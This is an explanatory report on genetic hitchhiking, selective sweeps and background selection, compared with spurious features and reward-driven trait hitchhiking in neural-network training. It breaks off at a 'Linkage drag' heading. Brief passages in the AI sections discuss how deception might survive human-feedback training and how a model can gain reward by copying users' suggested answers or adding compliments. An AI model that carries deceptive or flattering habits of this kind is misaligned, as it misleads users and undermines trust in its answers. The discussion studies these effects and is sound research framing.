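# Genetic Hitchhiking and Spurious Features in Gradient Training

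## What are genetic hitchhiking and spurious features?

Genetic hitchhiking is the spread of a gene variant through a population because it sits close to a favoured variant on the same chromosome, whatever its own effect. John Maynard Smith and John Haigh introduced the term in 1974. In machine learning, a spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the training target without determining it, such as the grass in a photograph of a cow. Neural networks often learn to rely on such features. Both processes spread something for reasons other than its own merits. Since about 2022, people who discuss AI have disagreed over whether the two are the same phenomenon.

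### Alleles that travel together

A chromosome is a long molecule of DNA. Human cells hold 23 pairs of them, with one member of each pair coming from each parent. The DNA at many sites along a chromosome differs from person to person, and the different versions of a gene or DNA site in a population are called its alleles. New alleles arise by mutation, a change in the DNA. An allele's frequency is the share of chromosomes in the population that carry it. An allele reaches fixation when its frequency is 100%, so that no other version of that site remains in the population.

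Fitness is the number of offspring an individual is expected to leave, relative to others in the population. A beneficial mutation raises the fitness of its carriers, a harmful one lowers it, and a neutral one leaves it unchanged. If carriers leave 1% more offspring than everyone else, the mutation tends to become more common each generation. The frequency of a neutral mutation changes at random because some carriers happen to have more children than others, and most new neutral mutations vanish. A harmful mutation should become less common if only its own effect on fitness matters.

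Parents pass on long stretches of chromosome rather than one site at a time, so alleles at nearby sites tend to go to the same child. Geneticists call this tendency linkage, and recombination weakens it. When egg or sperm cells form, the two chromosomes of a pair line up and exchange segments, so the child receives a chromosome made of pieces from both. An exchange separates two alleles only if a break falls between their sites, which happens often for distant sites and rarely for close ones.

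A beneficial mutation, B, first arises in one individual, on one copy of a chromosome that already carries particular alleles at all its other sites. For example, that copy might have a neutral allele just to the left of B, a slightly harmful one just to the right, and another neutral allele at the far end. B's carriers leave more offspring, so copies of this chromosome multiply.

The allele at the far end is so distant from B that the two have only a 50% chance of staying together in each generation. Over ten generations in a line of descent, the chance that they never separate is below one in a thousand, so that allele gains almost nothing from B's success. Suppose a break separates each of the two close neighbours from B once in 10,000 births. Over 200 generations, the chance that a given neighbour never separates from B is still about 98%. If B's benefit outweighs the harm from a neighbouring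 allele and B reaches fixation quickly, both neighbours also reach a frequency of 100% or close to it.

Here B is the driver, the allele whose own effect on fitness causes the spread. Its two neighbours are passengers, which spread with the driver but either have no effect on fitness or lower it. The rapid rise of a beneficial allele to fixation, together with the DNA around it, is called a selective sweep. The length of DNA that spreads with the driver depends on the strength of selection and the rate of recombination.

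According to *Neutral Evolution*, an article in the journal eLife, a beneficial mutation that spreads quickly may carry hundreds of nearby mutations with it, whereas in regions with high recombination rates neutral mutations soon separate from their neighbours. After a sweep, nearly everyone carries the same version of a stretch of DNA that once had many versions, so geneticists suspect recent selection in parts of the human genome where people differ unusually little, according to *How harmful mutations hitchhike in the human genome* (2011), a post on the science blog The Panda's Thumb.

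### Features, targets and rewards

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the most common kind of training, each example comes with a target, which is the output the network should give, and the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets. A low loss is a good score, and this score plays roughly the role that fitness plays in evolution.

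Gradient descent is the standard way of lowering the loss. For each parameter, the training program calculates a derivative: how fast the loss would change if that parameter alone rose a little. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a parameter *w*, a loss *L* and a step size *η*, the rule is

*w* (new) = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*.

If the derivative is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the parameter falls by 0.02. The program then recalculates all the derivatives on a new batch of examples and steps again, repeating this many thousands of times. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes this as a search through the space of possible algorithms, in the direction that reduces the loss most steeply.

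The difference between gradient descent and evolution is clearest in comparison with local search, a cruder method that Cold Takes' *Supplement to Why AI alignment could be hard* illustrates with tic-tac-toe. The program starts with a random strategy, changes a few of its moves at random, and keeps the new strategy if it beats the old one. Any useless change made at the same time as a useful one is kept too, which is a simple form of hitchhiking. Gradient descent computes a separate derivative for every parameter instead of testing a group of changes together.

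That contrast is a reason to expect fewer passengers in a trained network than in a genome. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* notes that a breeder has to wait generations for a lucky mutation, while gradient descent adjusts each weight (the most common kind of parameter) on each training example. It argues that gradient descent should therefore be much more efficient at removing unwanted behaviour than a breeder trying to stop dogs from attacking strangers.

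In this report, a feature is a property of the input that can affect a network's output, such as an edge, a word, or a patch of green. A core feature determines the target wherever the model is used. A spurious feature correlates with the target in the training data but does not determine it.

Suppose someone trains a network to tell cows from camels on 1,000 photographs of each, and 950 of the cows stand on grass and 950 of the camels on sand. The shape of the animal is a core feature, and the grass is a spurious one. A network that responded only to the ground would label 1,900 of the 2,000 photographs correctly, or 95%. Detecting grass therefore lowers the loss, so gradient updates strengthen that feature. A network that relies on the ground will mislabel a cow on a beach as a camel.

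In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer to each example without a target output to match. A person or a program gives the answer a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more probable. A language model's answer may be hundreds or thousands of words long, and the reward is often a single number for the whole answer.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to an addition problem, and three are right. Two of the three right answers open with a compliment to the user, and so does one of the five wrong ones. The reward depends only on the arithmetic. Training raises the probability of the three right answers, including their compliments, and lowers the probability of the other five, so on balance compliments become more common. If the pattern was an accident of those eight answers, other questions will push the opposite way about as often, and the effects will roughly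 cancel out. If the model's answers with compliments are right more often across many questions, compliments will keep becoming more common.

### Where the comparison came from

Writers on AI safety had long used evolution as an analogy for training. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more offspring, but it produced people who want sex and use contraception. Similarly, a network that scores well in training may end up with aims that nobody intended. Hitchhiking came into that discussion as an exception to the analogy.

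In a LessWrong thread posted on 16 July 2022 as part of the *AI Questions Open Threads* series, a commenter defended the analogy between evolution and gradient descent, then listed some differences off the cuff. Under "Only in evolution", they named sex, genetic hitchhiking and junk DNA, but gave no argument for including hitchhiking. They also noted that parameters vary continuously while DNA letters are discrete, and that gradient descent can adjust all parameters at once. They thought none of these differences affected the basic analogy.

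A later forum commenter suggested why hitchhiking might be rarer in neural networks than in genomes. The commenter wanted an evolutionary analogy for how a bad trait such as deception might survive reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements set the reward. The analogy was a recessive allele that causes harm only in individuals who inherit two copies, and that can persist because a single copy does little damage or even helps. (This differs from hitchhiking because the two alleles compete for one site instead of sitting side by side.) The commenter then saw that the analogy failed because pieces of DNA stick together far more tightly than parameters do and are inherited in bulk, which makes hitchhiking common in genomes. The commenter offered a guess that chunks of a network might also update together, but probably only briefly and seldom.

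In November 2026, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer made the opposite claim in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a study of reinforcement learning in language models. They wrote that trait hitchhiking "follows the same law in evolution and in RL". The law is the Price equation, an identity that splits the change in a population's average trait into selection and transmission. Their population consists of pairs of a prompt and an answer, and a trait is any general property of a pair, or of the network's internal activity as it processes one. They call a trait a hitchhiker when the reward does not explicitly target it but it grows or shrinks because training has shifted probability from some answers to others. They then tracked such traits in small language models.

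So the disagreement is partly about which things get selected together. The second commenter was thinking of parameters, which gradient descent adjusts individually, while Soubki and colleagues were thinking of whole answers, and a reward for a whole answer cannot treat its parts separately.

### Passengers and shortcuts

The compliment and the grass both correlate with success in training, and both can be called spurious, but they spread for different reasons. An example from the November 2026 paper shows how easily those reasons can be confused. The male long-tailed widowbird, an African weaverbird, has tail feathers about half a metre long and wings of about 15 centimetres. Soubki and colleagues offer the tail as a trait that correlates with fitness without causing it.

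Yet the experiment they describe suggests that the long tail is a driver. In 1982 Malte Andersson trimmed some males' tails and glued the feathers to the tails of others, and the males with lengthened tails had greater mating success. Gluing on feathers changes nothing else about a bird, so if extra mates bring extra offspring, the tail raises fitness by its own effect.

Their other animal example suits the idea better. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats, though he had selected only for tameness.

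Andersson's method of changing one trait and leaving the rest alone also works on networks. Removing the compliment from a correct answer leaves the reward unchanged. The compliment is a passenger, a trait that spreads with a driver (here, correct arithmetic) and adds nothing to the score. But when the grass under the cows is replaced with sand, the training score drops sharply for the network that sorts animals by the ground they stand on. Its use of grass is a shortcut, a spurious feature that itself improves the training score but fails when the correlation breaks.

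Soubki and colleagues' definition of a hitchhiker covers both cases because it depends on whether the reward explicitly targets a trait, and a trait can help earn reward without being explicitly targeted. For example, if users' suggested answers are usually right, a model gains reward by copying them, even if the reward doesn't explicitly target copying.

A passenger depends on its driver, so once something separates the two, as recombination does on a chromosome, the score no longer favours the passenger. A shortcut needs no driver, so training keeps favouring it for as long as the correlation holds in the training data.

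Two questions remain. The first is what share of neutral and harmful alleles spread because of a neighbour, and how much of a trained network's behaviour depends on features that merely correlate with its target. The second is whether those features are passengers or shortcuts. If most are shortcuts, comparing their frequency with that of hitchhiking alleles would mean comparing two different things.

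## How does a favoured allele carry its neighbours with it?

How often alleles hitchhike depends first on how much DNA a single sweep carries along. Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, worked this out for the simplest case: one favoured mutation, one neutral site on the same chromosome, and recombination between them. Their result turns almost entirely on one ratio, the rate of recombination divided by the strength of selection. (The word itself is slightly older. Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, traces it to Kojima and Schaffer, who in 1967 modelled two favoured mutations rising together.)

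### The driver's rise

Take a population of *N* individuals, who between them carry 2*N* copies of a chromosome. One copy acquires the favoured allele B, and every other copy carries the older version, b. Suppose each copy of B raises its carrier's fitness by *s*, so that for every copy of b that reaches the next generation, 1 + *s* copies of B do. (Some textbooks use *s* for the advantage of having two copies. Their formulas then contain a 4 where the one below has a 2.)

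The arithmetic is easiest with odds, meaning the number of B copies divided by the number of b copies. Each generation multiplies the odds by 1 + *s*. They start at about 1/(2*N*), and when only one copy of b remains they stand at about 2*N*. So the odds have to grow by a factor of about (2*N*)², which takes

*t* ≈ (2/*s*) × ln(2*N*) generations,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *N* = 10,000 and *s* = 0.01, that is 200 × 9.9, or about 1,980 generations.

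The frequency of B follows an S-shaped logistic curve. In this example, B spends about 530 generations below 1%, climbs from 1% to 99% in about 920, and takes another 530 to replace the remaining copies of b.

### The neighbour's chance of staying attached

Recombination separates the neutral site from B's site with probability *r* per generation. For any chromosome present after the sweep, we can trace the ancestry of its neutral site back through the generations. Recombination moves that ancestry off the B chromosomes only if the B chromosome is paired with one carrying b, because if both carry B, the neutral site sits beside a copy of B either way.

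When B has reached frequency *x*, the partner carries b with probability 1 − *x*, so the chance of separation in that generation is *r*(1 − *x*). The curve is symmetrical, with as much time below 50% as above it, so 1 − *x* averages one half over the sweep. The expected number of separations is therefore *r* × *t*/2, which equals (*r*/*s*) × ln(2*N*), and the probability of none at all is

P(attached) ≈ e^(−*rt*/2) = (2*N*)^(−*r*/*s*).

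This is the derivation in LibreTexts' *The Effects of Linked Selection*, a textbook chapter. It also gives the effect on diversity, the chance that two chromosomes picked at random carry different alleles at a site. If both chromosomes stayed attached all the way back, both got their neutral allele from the single chromosome on which B arose, so they match (new mutations aside). If either one separated, the two differ about as often as they would have before the sweep. Hence

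diversity after ÷ diversity before ≈ 1 − (2*N*)^(−2*r*/*s*).

Maynard Smith and Haigh worked forwards in time instead, tracking the frequency of a neutral allele separately among B chromosomes and b chromosomes. All B chromosomes start with the same neutral allele. Recombination then reduces the difference in frequency between the groups by a fraction *r* each generation, but the b group is shrinking, so later generations contribute less and less. The final frequency is a sum over all generations, which they could not simplify.

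Their table of exact values is a good check on the shorter power formula. For a million chromosomes, *s* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.0005, the exact sum gives 49.8% as the share of final chromosomes that have separated from the original neighbour, and the power formula gives 49.9%. The approximation they printed beside it, (*r*/*s*) × ln *N*, gives 69%, because it works well only when few chromosomes have separated.

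Later theory uses the same expressions. *Recent progress in coalescent theory* (2009) presents a theorem by Durrett and Schweinsberg based on the probability exp(−*r*(log *N*)/*s*), which is the power formula in another notation. *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection* (Stephan, 2021) uses the same sweep time, and its diversity formula reduces to the one above when the linked site is neutral.

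### A worked example

Recombination rates are typically around 10⁻⁸ per base pair (one letter of DNA) per generation. Two sites 10,000 base pairs apart then separate in about one birth in 10,000. With *N* = 10,000 and *s* = 0.01 as before, and a neutral allele that stood at 10% before the sweep, the formulas give:

| Distance from B | *r* | Chance of staying attached | Diversity left | 10% allele, if it was on B's first chromosome | 10% allele, if it was not |
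|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 base pairs | 0.0001 | 91% | 18% | 92% | 1% |
| 100,000 base pairs | 0.001 | 37% | 86% | 43% | 6% |
| 1,000,000 base pairs | 0.01 | 0.005% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Diversity is back to half its old level about 35,000 base pairs from B on either side. *Pervasive Natural Selection in the Drosophila Genome?*, a review of fruit-fly genetics, gives a consistent rule of thumb that a sweep affects roughly 0.1 × *s*/*r* base pairs, where *r* is now measured per base pair. For a 1% advantage, that is 100,000 base pairs in all.

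The curve also fits data from real chromosomes. Drug-resistant malaria parasites from Thailand have little or no diversity close to *dhfr*, a gene in which resistance mutations arise, and diversity increases with distance from it. By fitting the formula to those data, LibreTexts estimates that the resistance allele took only about 40 generations to spread.

The simple formula treats B's rise as a smooth curve from the first copy, but a new mutation's early spread depends heavily on chance. Carriers may happen to leave no offspring, and a mutation with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of surviving its early generations. Those that survive mostly had an unusually good start. *The effect of hitch-hiking on neutral genealogies* puts this head start at a factor of 1/(2*s*), which is 50 in the example. That shortens B's rise by about 390 generations, leaving less time for recombination.

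Maynard Smith and Haigh knew this and expected the error to be very small, but the smooth curve can introduce substantial errors, according to *Random partitions approximating the coalescence of lineages during a selective sweep*. Zhao, Chi and Chen (2023), in *CEGA*, use a formula that allows for a finite population. With the numbers above, it leaves about 9% of diversity at 10,000 base pairs and 60% at 100,000, compared with 18% and 86% under the simple formula. The curve has the same shape, but a sweep reaches further than the simple formula implies.

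### Which neutral allele rides is chance

Nothing about a neutral allele affects where B arises. If the allele stands at 10%, B has a 10% chance of arising on a chromosome that carries it. At the nearer site in the table, the allele then ends at 91.5%. In the other 90% of cases it ends at 0.94%. The average over both is

0.1 × 91.5% + 0.9 × 0.94% = 10%,

exactly where it began. Any one sweep moves the allele violently, but the expected change is zero. Neutral hitchhiking has no average direction, and what it does reliably is remove diversity.

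The same reasoning covers new neutral mutations. Each one starts on a single chromosome out of 2*N*, so its expected final frequency and its chance of eventually fixing are both 1/(2*N*), with or without sweeps. If each copy of a site mutates with probability *u* per generation, then on average 2*Nu* mutations arise per generation and *u* of them eventually fix. Sweeps change when neutral mutations fix, often causing several to fix at once, but not their long-run rate of fixation. *Molecular Clock of Neutral Mutations in a Fitness-Increasing Evolutionary Process* reports this in bacteria adapting to heat, where hitchhiking drove neutral mutations to fixation at about the rate at which they arose.

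### Harmful passengers

A harmful allele tends to become rarer, but it can spread if it has the right neighbour. Suppose B increases fitness by 5% and arises beside an allele that reduces it by 2%. A chromosome with both has fitness 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029, nearly 3% higher than the ordinary chromosome. Without recombination, selection acts on the two alleles as a unit, so the pair spreads. If the neighbour had reduced fitness by 6%, the pair would have had a fitness of 0.987, and selection would have removed B along with it.

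Mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of a cell, have their own small genome, which hardly recombines. *Selection promotes age-dependent degeneration of the mitochondrial genome* describes cells in which mutations that looked harmful had become abundant on the same genomes as a favoured one. The favoured mutations were abundant in many cells, but when a harmful-looking one occurred on its own in another cell, it was rare there.

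Recombination can change the outcome by producing a chromosome with B and the healthy version of the neighbour. That chromosome has the full 5% advantage, so it gains about 2% per generation on chromosomes that carry both B and the harmful allele. If it appears during the sweep and survives, it takes over, and the harmful allele rises for a while and then falls back.

So a harmful passenger becomes permanent only if no such chromosome gets established in time. Maynard Smith and Haigh calculated a closely related probability. If a neighbouring site is under much weaker selection than B, the sweep eliminates the version that B did not arise beside with probability roughly e^(−*Nr*). This does not depend on the advantage *s*, because a stronger driver sweeps faster and allows fewer recombinant chromosomes, but each of those is more likely to survive, and the two effects roughly cancel. Maynard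 Smith and Haigh checked a version of the formula with simulated populations of 200 chromosomes. In one set of runs, B reached fixation 35 times and the other version of the neighbour disappeared in 16 of them, compared with about 19 predicted.

For a population of 10,000, e^(−*Nr*) is about 90% at 1,000 base pairs from B, 37% at 10,000, and well under 0.01% at 100,000. The region from which a mildly harmful allele can hitchhike to fixation is therefore much narrower than the region in which neutral diversity falls.

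Another limit applies to the pair as a unit. *Adaptive gene introgression after secondary contact* models a useful allele that enters one population from another with harmful alleles attached. They can all reach fixation together only if the chromosome's net advantage exceeds the rate at which recombination breaks it up. With a net advantage of 3%, this condition rules out only sites millions of base pairs apart, so the e^(−*Nr*) limit is the one that matters in ordinary cases.

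A sweep also eliminates the harmful alleles on the chromosomes that B displaces. In the simulations in *Evidence for Hitchhiking of Deleterious Mutations within the Human Genome*, a sweep reduced the total number of harmful variants nearby, but at intermediate rates of recombination it left more of them at high frequency, and the total loss of fitness stayed the same.

### Why Maynard Smith and Haigh wanted the model

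They were trying to defend the neutral theory of molecular evolution, which others had proposed. The theory holds that most genetic variation within a species has no effect on fitness, so the amount of variation depends on mutation and on genetic drift, the random change in allele frequencies. Drift is weaker in larger populations, which should therefore be more diverse. The predicted diversity is *H* = 4*Nu*/(1 + 4*Nu*), where *N* is the population size and *u* the mutation rate. If 4*Nu* is 0.1, diversity is 9%. In a population a hundred times larger, it is 91%.

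Surveys of proteins in the 1960s and 1970s found a much narrower spread than that. Charlesworth (2011), in *Molecular population genomics*, gives early estimates of 12% for a species of fruit fly and 7% for humans. Maynard Smith and Haigh calculated that if diversity lies between 10% and 50% in every species, the neutral theory allows only about a ninefold range in *Nu*, and they did not believe population sizes were that similar.

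Sweeps offered a solution because their effect barely depends on population size. Under drift alone, a population takes about *N* generations to lose half its neutral diversity, so a population of 100 million should keep its diversity 10,000 times longer than a population of 10,000. The time hitchhiking takes to do the same grows only with the square of ln(2*N*), so it is about 4 times longer in the larger population.

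They estimated the size of this effect under one set of assumptions, with *s* = 0.01 and a favoured allele completing its sweep somewhere in the genome every 21 generations. In a population of a million, hitchhiking then halves diversity in about 158,000 generations, while drift takes about a million. In a population of 10,000, with a sweep every 14 generations, drift takes 10,000 generations and hitchhiking takes 75,000. They called this a "last ditch attempt to save the neutral mutation theory", and thought it had partly succeeded.

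Motoo Kimura, the neutral theory's leading advocate, did not accept this defence of it. Ohta and Kimura (1975), in *The effect of selected linked locus on heterozygosity of neutral alleles*, added up the diversity that a neutral site contributes over all the generations until one of its alleles is lost. They concluded that hitchhiking is generally unimportant and becomes significant only when *r* is smaller than *s*. That condition was hardly in dispute, since the 1974 formula also leaves diversity unchanged at *r* = *s*. The disagreement was over the cumulative effect of sweeps.

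Haigh and Maynard Smith's 1976 reply distinguished a new neutral mutation appearing while selection is already changing a nearby site from a new favoured mutation appearing among existing neutral variants. They thought the second case was the important one. Ohta and Kimura (1976), in *Hitch-hiking effect*, answered that the second case requires a constant flow of mutations that have a large advantage from the moment they arise, at a rate independent of the environment and population size. If the rate did depend on them, hitchhiking would vary between species as much as population size does, and could not explain why their diversity is so similar. They also thought that a large population would usually already contain rare copies of the useful allele, which recombination had long since spread over many genetic backgrounds.

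Geneticists now call that last case a soft sweep, a term they also use when several copies of a favoured mutation arise separately. In a soft sweep, several genetic backgrounds become more common together, so neighbouring sites lose less diversity than in a sweep from a single copy (Stephan 2019, *Selective Sweeps*; LibreTexts).

Ohta and Kimura's scepticism that hitchhiking solves the original puzzle has held up fairly well. Charlesworth judged in 2008 that hitchhiking probably does not explain the results of the protein surveys, and that selection probably maintains many of those protein variants. The model proved more useful from the late 1980s, when geneticists began to see that fruit flies have unusually little diversity where recombination is rare. The *r*/*s* ratio predicts this pattern, but so does background selection.

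### Genetic draft

Each sweep raises or lowers the frequency of a nearby neutral allele at random, depending on whether the new mutation arose beside it. Over many sweeps these changes look like genetic drift, but drift fades as the population grows. Gillespie (2000), in *The neutral theory in an infinite population*, called the effect of repeated sweeps genetic draft and found that it persists even in an infinite population.

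In a model from the LibreTexts chapter, diversity at a site is proportional to the average number of generations since two chromosomes shared an ancestor there. In a population of size *N*, drift brings two lines of descent together with probability 1/(2*N*) per generation, and sweeps do so at a separate rate. If one sweep starts per million base pairs every million generations (roughly what the chapter estimates for fruit flies), each sweep takes 1,000 generations, and recombination is 10⁻⁸ per base pair, then sweeps bring the two lines together about once in 5 million generations, whatever the population size.

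In a population of one million, the average time back to a shared ancestor is about 1.4 million generations with sweeps and 2 million without. In a population of 100 million, it is 4.9 million with sweeps and 200 million without. With sweeps, a population 100 times larger therefore has only about 3.4 times the diversity, and the average time never exceeds 5 million generations, however large the population.

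This calculation holds the rate of sweeps constant. A larger population also produces more favoured mutations, and if that makes sweeps more frequent, diversity can fall as the population grows, as Gillespie found. He also found that harmful mutations reach fixation more often in larger populations, the opposite of what happens under drift alone.

Barton (2000), in *Genetic hitchhiking*, thought sweeps were unlikely to be frequent enough to add significantly to the drift of neutral alleles. The case for genetic draft is strongest in populations that adapt fast. Neher (2013), in *Genetic Draft, Selective Interference, and Population Genetics of Rapid Adaptation*, reviews work on bacteria, yeast, influenza and HIV, where many favoured mutations compete at once and the fate of a new one depends mainly on the genome in which it arises. A mutation stays associated with a fit or unfit genome for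 many generations, so the effects build up, whereas the random changes of drift are independent from one generation to the next. In these populations, harmful mutations can reach high frequency because they arose in a fit genome.

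## How do background selection and linkage drag work?

Linkage can cause an allele to be lost as well as to spread. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, and as selection removes them, it also removes neutral alleles on the same stretch of chromosome. Charlesworth, Morgan and Charlesworth (1993) named this process background selection in *The Effect of Deleterious Mutations on Neutral Molecular Variation* and calculated how much it reduces diversity. They came across it while simulating the evolution of self-fertilisation, when neutral mutations were fixed or lost faster than the standard formulas predicted.

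### Neutral alleles on doomed chromosomes

A harmful mutation lowers fitness by *s* in an individual with two copies and by *hs* in an individual with one, where *h*, the dominance coefficient, is the fraction of the full harm that a single copy does. For a typical harmful mutation in fruit flies, *hs* is about 0.02, and selection removes the mutation within about 50 generations even in an infinitely large population. If the mutation is on a stretch of chromosome that never recombines, selection also removes a neutral allele that arises beside it.

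Neutral alleles need much longer than that to become common. Those that reach fixation take about 4*N* generations on average in a population of *N* individuals, so nearly all of them were carried on chromosomes free of harmful mutations. Neutral diversity is therefore what it would be if the population contained only those chromosomes.

Let *U* be the number of new harmful mutations an individual receives per generation on its two copies of the stretch. Each copy then gains *U*/2 per generation, while selection removes a fraction *hs* of the harmful mutations already present. Gains and losses balance when the average copy carries *U*/(2*hs*) of them. If each mutation multiplies fitness by the same factor, the number per copy follows a Poisson distribution, in which the share of copies with none is *e* raised to minus the average. So

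diversity with background selection ÷ diversity without ≈ e^(−*U*/(2*hs*)).

With *U* = 0.02 and *hs* = 0.01, the average copy carries one harmful mutation, and e^(−1), or about 37%, of neutral diversity remains.

Charlesworth and colleagues checked the formula by following neutral mutations through simulated populations with 1,024 sites subject to harmful mutation. With *U* = 0.01 and *hs* = 0.02, the formula predicts that 78% of diversity remains, and the simulations gave between 73% and 84%, depending on population size. The formula fails when *N* × *hs* is below about 1, because drift then overwhelms selection and the harmful mutations behave like neutral ones.

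Like sweeps, background selection does not change the long-run rate of neutral fixation. In a population of 10,000 with 37% clean chromosomes, a new neutral mutation has a 37% chance of landing on a clean one. If it does, it competes with about 7,400 clean chromosomes instead of all 20,000, so its chance of fixing is 1 in 7,400. Its overall chance of fixing is therefore 1 in 20,000, the same as without background selection. Neutral mutations that fix do so sooner, in about 14,700 generations instead of 40,000.

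### How recombination rescues neutral alleles

Recombination with a chromosome that lacks the harmful mutation can separate a neutral allele from it, but only before selection removes both. Selection takes about 1/*hs* generations, so a harmful mutation matters mainly if its recombination rate with the neutral site, *r*, is below *hs*. *Explaining Low Levels of DNA Sequence Variation in Regions of the Drosophila Genome* (Hudson, 1995) found that a harmful region acts as if completely linked when *r* is far below *hs*, and as if absent when *r* is far above it.

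Richard Hudson and Norman Kaplan worked out formulas for this case in the mid-1990s, and Nordborg, Charlesworth and Charlesworth (1996), in *The effect of recombination on background selection*, extended them to any arrangement of sites and any mixture of selection strengths. To a good approximation, a site where harmful mutations arise at rate *u* per copy adds *u* × *hs*/(*hs* + *r*)² to the exponent. If harmful mutations arise evenly along a region and the neutral site is in the middle, the sum gives

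diversity with background selection ÷ diversity without ≈ e^(−*U*/(2*hs* + *M*)).

Here *M* is the length of the region in morgans. A morgan is the length of chromosome that averages one exchange per generation, and a centimorgan is a hundredth of that. Over short distances, one centimorgan means a 1% chance of recombination. When *M* is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier one. With *U* = 0.02 and *hs* = 0.01 as before, 61% of diversity remains in a region of 2 centimorgans, 85% in one of 10, and 98% in one of 100.

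When *M* is much larger than 2*hs*, the ratio is close to e^(−*U*/*M*), which doesn't depend on the strength of selection. Mildly harmful mutations linger, so each has a large effect on its closest neighbours but little beyond them. Severely harmful ones disappear quickly, and each has a small effect over a long distance, so the total effect is the same. *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations* applies this formula to a million base pairs of a simulated fruit-fly chromosome, with *U* = 0.003 and *M* = 0.01, and calculates that about 74% of diversity remains.

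Harmful mutations on other chromosomes also reduce neutral diversity. An individual with many of them leaves fewer offspring, so every neutral allele it carries is passed on less often, at least for a few generations. Each mutation has a tiny effect, but there are very many of them. According to *Background Selection From Unlinked Sites Causes Nonindependent Evolution of Deleterious Mutations*, they reduce diversity more than linked ones do when *U* for the whole genome is above 1, as it seems to be in humans.

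### Telling it apart from repeated sweeps

Fruit flies have low genetic diversity where recombination is rare, as both sweeps and background selection predict. Hudson rejected a low mutation rate in those regions as the explanation because related species differ as much there as elsewhere. Neutral differences between species build up at the mutation rate, so a lower rate should have produced fewer of them.

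Sweeps and background selection also have other effects in common. Pedersen, Bergman and colleagues (2026), in *Ubiquitous impact of natural selection on nucleotide diversity in 178 species of primates*, found that diversity was on average 40% lower in the regions with the least recombination than in those with the most. In every species with enough samples to check, rare alleles also made up more of the variation in the low-recombination regions. In their simulated chromosomes, sweeps and background selection each reproduced both patterns and reduced diversity more in larger populations. Neutral evolution reproduced neither pattern.

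To distinguish background selection from sweeps, researchers first tested whether background selection was strong enough to explain the observed loss of diversity. Using rough estimates of *U* = 1 for the whole fruit-fly genome and *hs* = 0.02, Hudson predicted that 37% of diversity would remain at one gene, *adh*, and 11% at another, *cta*. But he predicted 70% near the tip of the X chromosome, far above the observed level. He concluded that sweeps could explain the main features of the data and background selection could not explain the extreme cases. That conclusion depended on what the calculation counted as harmful. Brian Charlesworth later did a calculation that included transposable elements, pieces of DNA that insert themselves at new places in the genome. *Background selection as null hypothesis in population genomics* (Comeron, 2017) recounts that background selection then became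 a realistic explanation for the low diversity on the fourth chromosome, another case that Hudson's calculation could not explain.

Newer methods use the positions of the dips in diversity. A sweep lowers diversity around a site where a new allele has replaced an old one, while background selection lowers it around any DNA in which mutations are likely to do harm. Elyashiv, Sattath and colleagues (2016), in *A Genomic Map of the Effects of Linked Selection in Drosophila*, put both into one formula for diversity at a site:

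π = 2*u* / (2*u* + 1/(2*NB*) + *S*).

As in the model of genetic draft, drift and sweeps each bring two lines of descent together at their own rate. The rate for drift is 1/(2*NB*), where *B* is the fraction of diversity that background selection leaves, and the rate for sweeps is *S*. Mutations occur on the two lines at a total rate of 2*u*, and the two chromosomes differ if one occurs before the lines meet. Elyashiv and colleagues calculated *B* from the locations of genes and other functional DNA, and *S* from the sites where fruit flies had acquired new fixed alleles. They found that background selection and sweeps both matter in fruit flies. *On the Trail of Linked Selection*, a commentary on their work, gives the combined reduction in diversity as 70% to 90%.

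The same approach gives a different result for humans. Murphy, Elyashiv and colleagues (2023), in *Broad-scale variation in human genetic diversity levels is predicted by purifying selection*, found that background selection alone explains about 60% of the variation in diversity between stretches of a million base pairs. Adding sweeps did not improve the fit, and they estimated that almost none of the new alleles fixed in the human lineage had left a detectable sweep.

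An earlier human map had also fitted the data well, but only by assuming a harmful mutation rate more than four times the measured rate of all mutations. That suggested the map was attributing the effects of sweeps to background selection. Murphy and colleagues' best models fit the data with a plausible rate, which is a good reason to trust them more. Murphy and colleagues don't conclude that humans stopped adapting. Many human traits depend on a large number of alleles, and a small change in the frequency of each can shift the trait without any sweep. *Inferring demographic and selective histories from population genomic data* also fits human data well without favoured mutations, but doesn't rule out a modest number of weakly favoured ones.

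The 60% is a share of the differences between regions, and the share of diversity lost is much smaller. *Background selection in recombining genomes and its consequences* (Li and Berg, 2026) gives an average of about 83% of diversity remaining in humans, and about 60% in the most affected parts of the genome. The average in fruit flies, whose genome is more compact, is about 30%.

Self-fertilising plants show how much recombination matters to background selection, because their paired chromosomes are mostly identical and exchanges between them change little. Mackintosh, Brault and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Reduction in Genetic Diversity from Background Selection under Non-equilibrium Demography*, estimated that background selection leaves 44% of diversity in *Capsella orientalis*, which mostly fertilises itself, and 89% in its outcrossing relative *Capsella grandiflora*. This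 twofold difference is much smaller than the fortyfold difference in the two species' actual diversity, so most of the gap must have other causes.

### Hill–Robertson interference

William Hill and Alan Robertson showed in 1966 that selection at one site also lowers the chance that a favoured mutation at a linked site will reach fixation. Without recombination, two favoured mutations that arise on different chromosomes can never end up on the same one, so one has to displace the other.

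Harmful mutations also interfere with selection at nearby sites. A favoured mutation with a 0.5% advantage normally has about a 1% chance of surviving its early generations. If it arises beside a mutation that reduces fitness by 1% and can't separate from it, selection removes both. In the earlier example, where only 37% of chromosomes are free of harmful mutations, its chance of survival falls to about 0.37%. Weak selection against harmful alleles becomes less effective in the same way, so more of them persist. This seems to happen in low-recombination parts of the fruit-fly genome. Several DNA sequences can encode the same protein, and Nordborg and colleagues note that the slightly better ones are less common there.

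### Linkage drag

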